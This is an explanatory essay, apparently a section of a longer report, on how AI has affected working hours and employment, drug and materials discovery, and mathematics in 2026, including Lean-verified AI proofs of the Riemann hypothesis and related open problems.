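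Retirement is a closer comparison, since most pensioners have an income and few people expect them to work. Studies of its effects conflict. An American study found that retirement made mental health 6% to 9% worse. A French study followed about 15,000 people for up to seven years on either side of retirement and found that fatigue and depression fell. Other research found that people can have too little or too much free time, but that having a lot was not a problem when they spent it with others or on something they considered productive.

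Balwit also thought the landed gentry of earlier centuries, with their balls, hunting and letter-writing, "seem to have been fine". Keynes had seen much the same class as a warning, but neither had measurements to support their view.

### A thousand dollars a month

A randomised trial of cash payments provides more evidence on whether people would choose leisure if they could afford it. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The money came with no conditions. Participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois.

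Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also two percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else.

People do take more free time when they get richer, as Keynes assumed, but not much. The payments raised the average household's income by about 40%. If every further rise of 40% took another 1.3 hours off the week, an eightfold rise in income would take off only about eight hours. That is a crude extrapolation from a small part of the range. A permanent income for everybody could have a much larger effect, which no trial of this kind can measure. The participants knew the money would stop after three years, so they had a good reason to keep a job.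 In addition, $1,000 a month is not enough to live on, and their friends were still at work during the day.

### Where the saved time goes

AI might also give people more leisure while they keep their jobs, by helping them finish work sooner. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

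Chatbots saved their users 3% of their working time on average, according to an earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025). In a Danish working week of 37 hours, that is a little over an hour. In the survey, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks for their job, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

Official records also show that, two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users worked the same hours for the same pay as comparable non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than 2%, so if users had taken the whole 3% of time they saved as time off, the drop in hours would have shown up. The result was the same for daily users.

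Chatbots also created work. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots or invested in them, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks. Around a third of the new AI-related tasks were checking the output or making sure it followed the rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten still had extra work because of AI, mostly because students were using it.

Other studies suggest that AI lengthens the workday. Wei Jiang and colleagues, in *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), used time diaries kept by Americans between 2004 and 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer hours and have less leisure. However, people in these occupations did not necessarily use AI, and the pandemic changed office work in the same years.

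Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying AI use at an American technology company with about 200 employees, and described the results in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, and let work spill into lunch breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study covered only one company and had no comparison group. But Danish payroll records could easily miss this kind of extra work, since a salaried employee who sends a prompt after dinner doesn't usually log the time. The Danish figures are therefore stronger evidence against a large gain in leisure than against a longer working day.

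People can end up working as much as before, or more, when they get a labour-saving tool. Most employees can't choose their hours. Their contract sets 37 or 40 hours a week, and someone who finishes early gets something else to do. Self-employed people can choose, but they have competitors. Suppose a translator does 40 documents in a 40-hour week and charges $100 for each, earning $4,000. AI then cuts the time per document by a fifth, so the same work takes 32 hours and the translator could take a day off every week. But every other translator has the same AI, and if competition pushes the price down by a fifth as well, 40 documents bring in only $3,200. To earn $4,000 again, the translator has to do 50 documents, which takes the full 40 hours, and all the benefit goes to the customers.

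Jiang and colleagues found that the working day lengthened most where competition was strongest and workers had little bargaining power, as one would expect if this explanation is right. The explanation also implies that better AI won't shorten the week by itself. Someone has to turn the gain into time off, through a contract for fewer hours, a union agreement or a law. Americans' hours fell for more than a century before 1970, and the labour movement had to fight for much of that reduction.

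### Joblessness without leisure

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With other researchers, they judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of how much dexterity, originality and social skill each job requires. They then applied the model to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, though newspapers often reported the result as a forecast of mass unemployment.

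Thirteen years later, American unemployment is low. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But the rate counts only people who are looking for work, and it fell because people stopped looking. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and by a million over the year. Some of those people retired, which may be the leisure they wanted, and others probably gave up. One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

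Office employment looks weaker. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated in November that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly stopped hiring rather than dismissed staff.

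The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used to estimate it. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon assumed the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 had continued and got about twice as many missing jobs. Levanon is Burning Glass's chief economist, so the difference doesn't come from rival groups of researchers. A missing job doesn't necessarily mean an idle person, because someone who would have become an office worker may be working as a nurse.

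It is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. Output in the main office industries kept growing while employment fell, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), as would happen if machines were taking over some of the work. But employment there peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and no chatbot could have had such an effect within weeks. The Burning Glass researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. Their data end in December 2024, before AI agents could finish a day's programming on their own.

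In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its recent average. If AI is the cause, the free time is going to graduates who can't find a first job and have no income to enjoy it, while people who already have jobs work as long as they did before. This is much closer to Meade's prediction than to Keynes's, though so far on a small scale.

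Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to create jobs for such people instead of paying them to stay at home. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposed using the revenue from AI to fund work in care, education and public services. He argued that workers can demand better conditions when employers have to compete for them, and those conditions could include shorter hours. American workers were not in a good position to give up pay for more free time in late 2026, because hourly pay had risen by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%. Anyone who wanted to keep the same standard of living had to work slightly more.

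## Laboratory science: from solving everything to waiting for experiments

AI has not shortened working hours yet, but many people who wanted AGI cared more about discoveries than about free time. I. J. Good had expected major advances in medicine every month, and Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, based a business plan on a similar hope. In 2010 he told investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". The founders meant this seriously, but the investors were confused, as Hassabis recalled in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) describes.

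Hassabis also compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, according to IBTimes UK. But solving "everything else" is a much vaguer goal than Apollo's, which everybody could see had been met. The plan also assumes that the other problems remain unsolved mainly for lack of intelligence. That may be true of mathematics, where no experiment is needed, but a biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait for the results.

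### AlphaFold and the 2020 contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory could take years. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest every two years to see how well computers can predict these shapes. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and compare the predictions with the real shapes. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a program puts in the right place. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

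In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87 on the hardest proteins. It had learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had published over half a century, and from the sequences of related proteins in many species. Those sequences help because two distant parts of a chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits AlphaFold 2 with solving a "fifty-year grand challenge". DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

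AlphaFold raised hopes because one program had overtaken decades of specialist work. But predicting protein shapes was an unusually suitable problem because, unlike most questions in biology, it had both data that experimenters had already collected and a contest that clearly tested every answer.

Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug. Researchers have to know that blocking the protein would help patients. Chemists then need a molecule that sticks to it but not to thousands of other proteins, reaches the right organ and doesn't poison the liver. AlphaFold 2 did none of this, though a later version predicts how small molecules attach to proteins.

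### The compressed twenty-first century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a more careful version of the hope in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He predicted that "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He called this the "compressed 21st century". He meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thought it could come as early as 2026.

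Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would solve everything in days. He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are little use without planes. Cells take days to grow, and animal experiments take months. Biologists also lack data that separate one effect from thousands of others, partly because changing one thing in the body changes many more. Institutions slow down clinical trials, and no amount of intelligence can get around physical laws. This is the economists' bottleneck argument applied to a laboratory. Amodei's caution seems to come more from his experience as a biologist than from any failed forecast.

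He still expected a speed-up of ten times or more. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which he took as a sign of skill. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

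But repeated success can also come from better laboratories and more money. CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many bacterial oddities, and even a very intelligent researcher might have had to test a lot of them to learn which one mattered.

Amodei doubted that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he was open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though that rate is at least as fast. His reason is that each experiment takes a minimum time and researchers need several rounds, each of which depends on the last. They can't finish those rounds in a year, but over ten years they could run thousands of separate projects side by side.

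### A drug discovered overnight

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight for safety tests, human trials and official review. If AI cut the discovery to a single night, patients would get the drug after eight years instead of twelve. Making discovery more than a thousand times faster would make the whole process only one and a half times faster.

AI might also discover a hundred drugs that night, and companies could test them all at once, but most would fail. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs that a drug works, and Phase 3 trials check this in more patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator, showing that about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3. At these rates, about six of the hundred drugs would pass all three. If AI chose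 drugs well enough to double the Phase 2 pass rate, about thirteen would. Choosing better drugs could therefore matter more than finding the same ones faster.

Amodei expected better drugs to shorten the trials too. He blamed much of the delay on drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life. Small benefits are hard to detect without a large trial, and as a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thought two would have been enough. But COVID was spreading fast, so researchers soon saw whether vaccinated people caught it less often. If a disease takes years to get worse, even an excellent drug may need a long trial to prove that its benefit lasts. Amodei accepted that this would be a particular problem for anti-ageing drugs.

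### New materials that may not be new

Materials science looked like the next success after AlphaFold. In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The company compared the results to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. At the same time, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders, software identifies the product from X-ray measurements, and an AI system chooses the next recipe. They reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

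Other chemists disputed both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reexamined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. About two-thirds of the A-Lab's reported successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The Berkeley team defended the project as a demonstration that a laboratory can run itself. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but identifying the products was now the difficult part.

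In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a November 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students. The paper reported on 1,018 researchers at a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its teams in random order. Researchers with the tool were said to have discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both prominent MIT economists, had praised the paper but withdrew their support.

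The paper was so welcome because it offered what the field lacked, a randomised experiment on real research with discoveries as the outcome. After MIT's announcement, anyone who became more optimistic because of the paper's numbers should return to their earlier view, but the announcement doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

### Rentosertib

Drug trials provide better evidence, because they compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and eventually kills, and the standard drugs only slow it down. The company Insilico Medicine used its AI software to pick a protein called TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) puts the time from finding the target to choosing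 the molecule at about 18 months. Insilico says similar work takes the industry two and a half to four years on average.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months and the reported cost of $150,000 are the industry's own figures. Another review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, reports that critics of an earlier AI-designed molecule objected that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

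From June 2023, doctors at 22 sites in China enrolled 71 patients in a 12-week trial. They gave 54 patients one of three doses of rentosertib and the other 17 a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking the drug. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9. The placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres on average, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6.

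The difference between the two groups, about 119 millilitres, is the best estimate of the drug's effect. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts its 95% interval at about −11 to 248 millilitres, so the trial doesn't quite rule out no effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the 98.4 millilitres a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that figure compares patients with their own earlier measurements. The trial also tested three doses, and the best of them is likely to look somewhat better than it really is.

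Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. The result is promising for a small, early trial and is a good reason to run a larger one.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in that bigger trial on 9 September 2026. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how quickly their lung function declines, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. If AI had discovered rentosertib in a day instead of 18 months, the results might have come in spring 2028.

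More than two years passed between the last patient finishing the Chinese Phase 2 trial and the first patient starting Phase 3, which is longer than Insilico took to discover the drug. The delay probably had less to do with biology than with planning, money and permissions. AI might shorten it, since much of this work is paperwork.

### The drug closest to approval

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the drug company Takeda acquired from Nimbus Therapeutics. In a Phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on a rival pill (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster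 hope in Q1* (2026).

To develop zasocitinib, Nimbus used physical simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that researchers already knew. If the FDA approves the drug, some people will call it the first AI drug, but Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

Zasocitinib also suggests how long a good drug takes without an emergency. Nimbus started a mid-stage trial in August 2021, according to the investment blog LifeSciVC, so the drug will have taken more than five and a half years to get from that trial to a decision. Amodei thought a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year. He was writing about a world with powerful AI and perhaps much better drugs, but its patients, doctors and regulators would be much the same.

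It is still unclear whether AI chooses better drugs. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to pass Phase 1 more often than others, but that this advantage may not last in later trials. Insilico's own researchers have noted that such drugs fail in Phase 2 about as often as any others. One explanation is that AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at identifying which protein to block. For example, Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the candidate got no further than an early trial.

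### More papers on fewer topics

Published papers cover nearly all of science, far more than trials of a few drugs. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, using a language model trained to recognise natural-science papers that used AI. The model identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it went on to lead a project 1.37 years sooner.

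The scientists who used AI might have done well without it. Someone who writes thirty papers has more chances to use AI in at least one of them than someone who writes three. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish what caused it.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another language model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. They describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But they compared two groups of papers, and the AI group made up less than 1% of the total, so the figure doesn't measure a decline in science as a whole. Part of the gap may come from wording, because papers that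 use neural networks tend to describe them in similar terms.

They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Researchers in a new field usually build on each other's work, but those following a popular AI paper seem to work separately, and they sometimes duplicate each other's work. Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, as they had been for protein shapes, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Questions with little data could therefore fall behind even if they matter more.

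*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) treats AI's net effect on scientific creativity as an open question. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, most of the AI analysed data that people had already collected. Amodei expects powerful AI to go beyond this and design and run its own experiments. Such an AI might produce data on neglected questions, which could reverse the narrowing.

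### Directing, doing and consenting

Amodei's AI biologist would control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. This would reverse the supervisor role, with AI setting the tasks and people doing the manual work. Robots may take over some of that work. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, who do much of the laboratory work, compared with 2.89 in other teams. But a project that mostly analyses existing data needs fewer people, so the difference may have little to do with automation.

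People still choose the questions. Insilico's software suggested TNIK, but people had decided to look for a treatment for lung fibrosis rather than something more profitable. People also judge the results, and the A-Lab dispute shows the risk of leaving that to software. Some of these judgements depend on values, which more data can't settle. If rentosertib helps patients breathe but also causes more serious side effects, regulators and patients will have to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm.

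Peter Thiel objected to the idea that people could eat popcorn and watch the future unfold. Drug trials, for example, still need people to take part. The new rentosertib trial involves 320 patients, some of whom will take a placebo for a year while their disease gets worse. A hundred trials of that size would need 32,000 volunteers. Amodei hopes that better cell models and simulations will reduce the number of trials, and they may. But before regulators could rely on a simulation, researchers would have to check its predictions against what happened to real patients, who would also have to volunteer.

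## Mathematics in 2026: are mathematicians now spectators?

Mathematicians, unlike biologists, don't have to wait for experiments. In 2026 AI systems solved many of the open problems in mathematics, including the most famous one, and mathematicians began to argue about what was left for them to do.

### Gowers's forecast

In the essay "Rough structure and classification" (2000), the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He expected computers to start as helpers, and wrote an imaginary conversation between a mathematician and a computer working on a problem together. Later, but within the century, he thought computers would become better than people at proving theorems, and the mathematician's job would shrink to using them well. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he shortened his estimate to "a small number of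 decades".

He predicted the direction correctly, but progress was faster than he expected. The two stages also overlapped. In 2026, some mathematicians used AI as a helper while other AI systems proved major theorems with hardly any help.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. If Riemann was right, the true count never differs from this estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, about 280 trillion primes lie below 10^16, and the estimate should be off by something like 100 million at most.

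On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement explaining who did what. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, one of them very new, and guided Claude to the matching situation for the primes. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The advances he lists span less than six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November.

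Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

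Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of computer code and a short outline that experts could not follow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the code made it worth taking seriously.

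### Trusting a proof nobody has read

The code is in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. As with a sudoku, checking the answer is mechanical even if finding it was very hard.

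People can still fool themselves with Lean. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) shows a "proof" that 2 = 2 consisting of the single word "sorry", which tells Lean that the real proof will come later. Anyone checking a long proof therefore has to look for steps that the author has assumed without proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

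Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, had listed what else to check: whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement or a similar one with altered definitions, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers had described such a bug in August.

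The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers answered all four questions for the Riemann hypothesis within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people ran the code successfully. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

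The first question, whether the Lean code states the paper's main theorem, is easy to overlook. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), looked at 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code and found about 38 where the code does not state that theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

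A mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself by studying them. He is right, but mathematicians rely on authority for most of the theorems they use, and this authority is unusually easy to test because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Proofs too big for one person are not new either. *Plus* gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which took over a hundred mathematicians. But somebody had understood each part of that proof, whereas no human had read most parts of Alpöge's proof when he released it.

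### Navier–Stokes and the quarrel over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

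Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had been using AI on the same family of equations. They extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower parts of the flow amplify them. Tao (2026) called their result remarkable and wrote that outside events had forced them to release it far earlier than planned. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and denies that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could have influenced its model.

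If Buckmaster is right, two mathematicians indirectly supplied the strategy that the agents carried out. OpenAI's account would mean that the agents worked without that help, though they could still have learned from what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof alone which account is correct.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's three results by how "digested" they were. People can read the Euler proof. The Navier–Stokes paper has a clear strategy and is readable in principle, but it needs to be written up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis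 existed only in Lean.

### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of those it tried. It later withdrew three proofs.

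One of the papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the formula for counting primes up to *x* can be off by roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For *x* = 10^16, that allows an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the full hypothesis, but nobody had proved anything comparable before. The result took more than the standard three hours. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

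Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The theorem concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, and it can be computed with well-known shortcuts. The new theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

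*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year had four. In August, Gowers pointed out that the famous AI results so far were counterexamples rather than proofs, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. That soon changed, and among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

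The ranking favours problems with a name and a long history. AI companies have an obvious reason to try those first, so AI may be able to solve a smaller share of ordinary research problems. The ranking also counts a proof that experts have understood and one that nobody has read equally.

### How much people did

People did the most in the Euler result, where three mathematicians turned heavily AI-assisted work into a proof that others can read. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was smaller but may have been essential, since he picked the direction. If OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof is correct, people chose the problem and started the agents. Most of the October results each came from a single prompt.

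In a remark quoted by The Decoder, Gowers considers a mathematician who usefully guides a language model to a major result, while the model does all the technical work and has the main ideas. He doubts that we would call the result a major achievement of the mathematician. By that standard, the October results are not a major achievement of any particular living mathematician. The Riemann proof is harder to judge, because at least one of the main ideas seems to have been Alpöge's.

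Quanta wrote that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide. But nobody has tested this by giving the same model the same October papers, without Alpöge, and seeing how far it gets. Claude's failure in August is weak evidence that it would fail again, because models were improving so quickly.

In the October release, everyone outside the companies was close to being a spectator. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Xiaolei Wu writes that he woke up on a family holiday to find almost all the major open problems in his field on OpenAI's list. Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used a trick from his papers. His earlier work contributed a great deal to these solutions, but he took no part in finding them.

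People can no longer count on keeping even the job of checking proofs. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had worked without AI, and another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres notes that people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

Few of them found it the entertainment that Bill Hibbard had expected, and they disagree about what to do instead of watching.

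### Bessis: the product is understanding

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that mathematics produces what the geometer Bill Thurston called "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. He illustrates this with his own second-best theorem. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to express it. Once he had the right definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book, the proof took a few easy pages. Yet mathematicians give the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and definitions are worth "zero points". He fears that AI could destroy the profession by taking over the proofs it rewards, while doing little of the conceptual work that he thinks matters.

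The Riemann proof supports him. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and the proof's 17 million lines of code did not help them understand why it is true. Tao (2026) had made a related point about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. Weather forecasters don't need the answer, so much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. An AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

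A bare proof is still worth something, however. As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that condition is now met.

Bessis could be right about the product of mathematics but wrong about who will make it. If AI also finds the best definitions and writes the best explanations, people will read mathematics rather than write it. This has already begun. Working with three AI systems, Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later. The guide still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, which is a good start towards a clear proof, though short proofs aren't always clear.

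### Etingof and Gerovitch: from ownership to judgment

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say the profession should give up its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first. An AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, so a list of papers no longer shows that its author is a good mathematician. They suggest that departments judge people by talks, discussion and oral examination. They also want mathematicians to spend more time choosing questions, interpreting AI results and repairing the existing literature.

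Ownership of results has always had drawbacks. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem on a conference slide and never wrote it up. Because he had already claimed it, nobody else had an incentive to write it up either. Credit is also becoming harder to assign. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta. Hexagon, a new site for posting papers, asks contributors how much of the text they understand.

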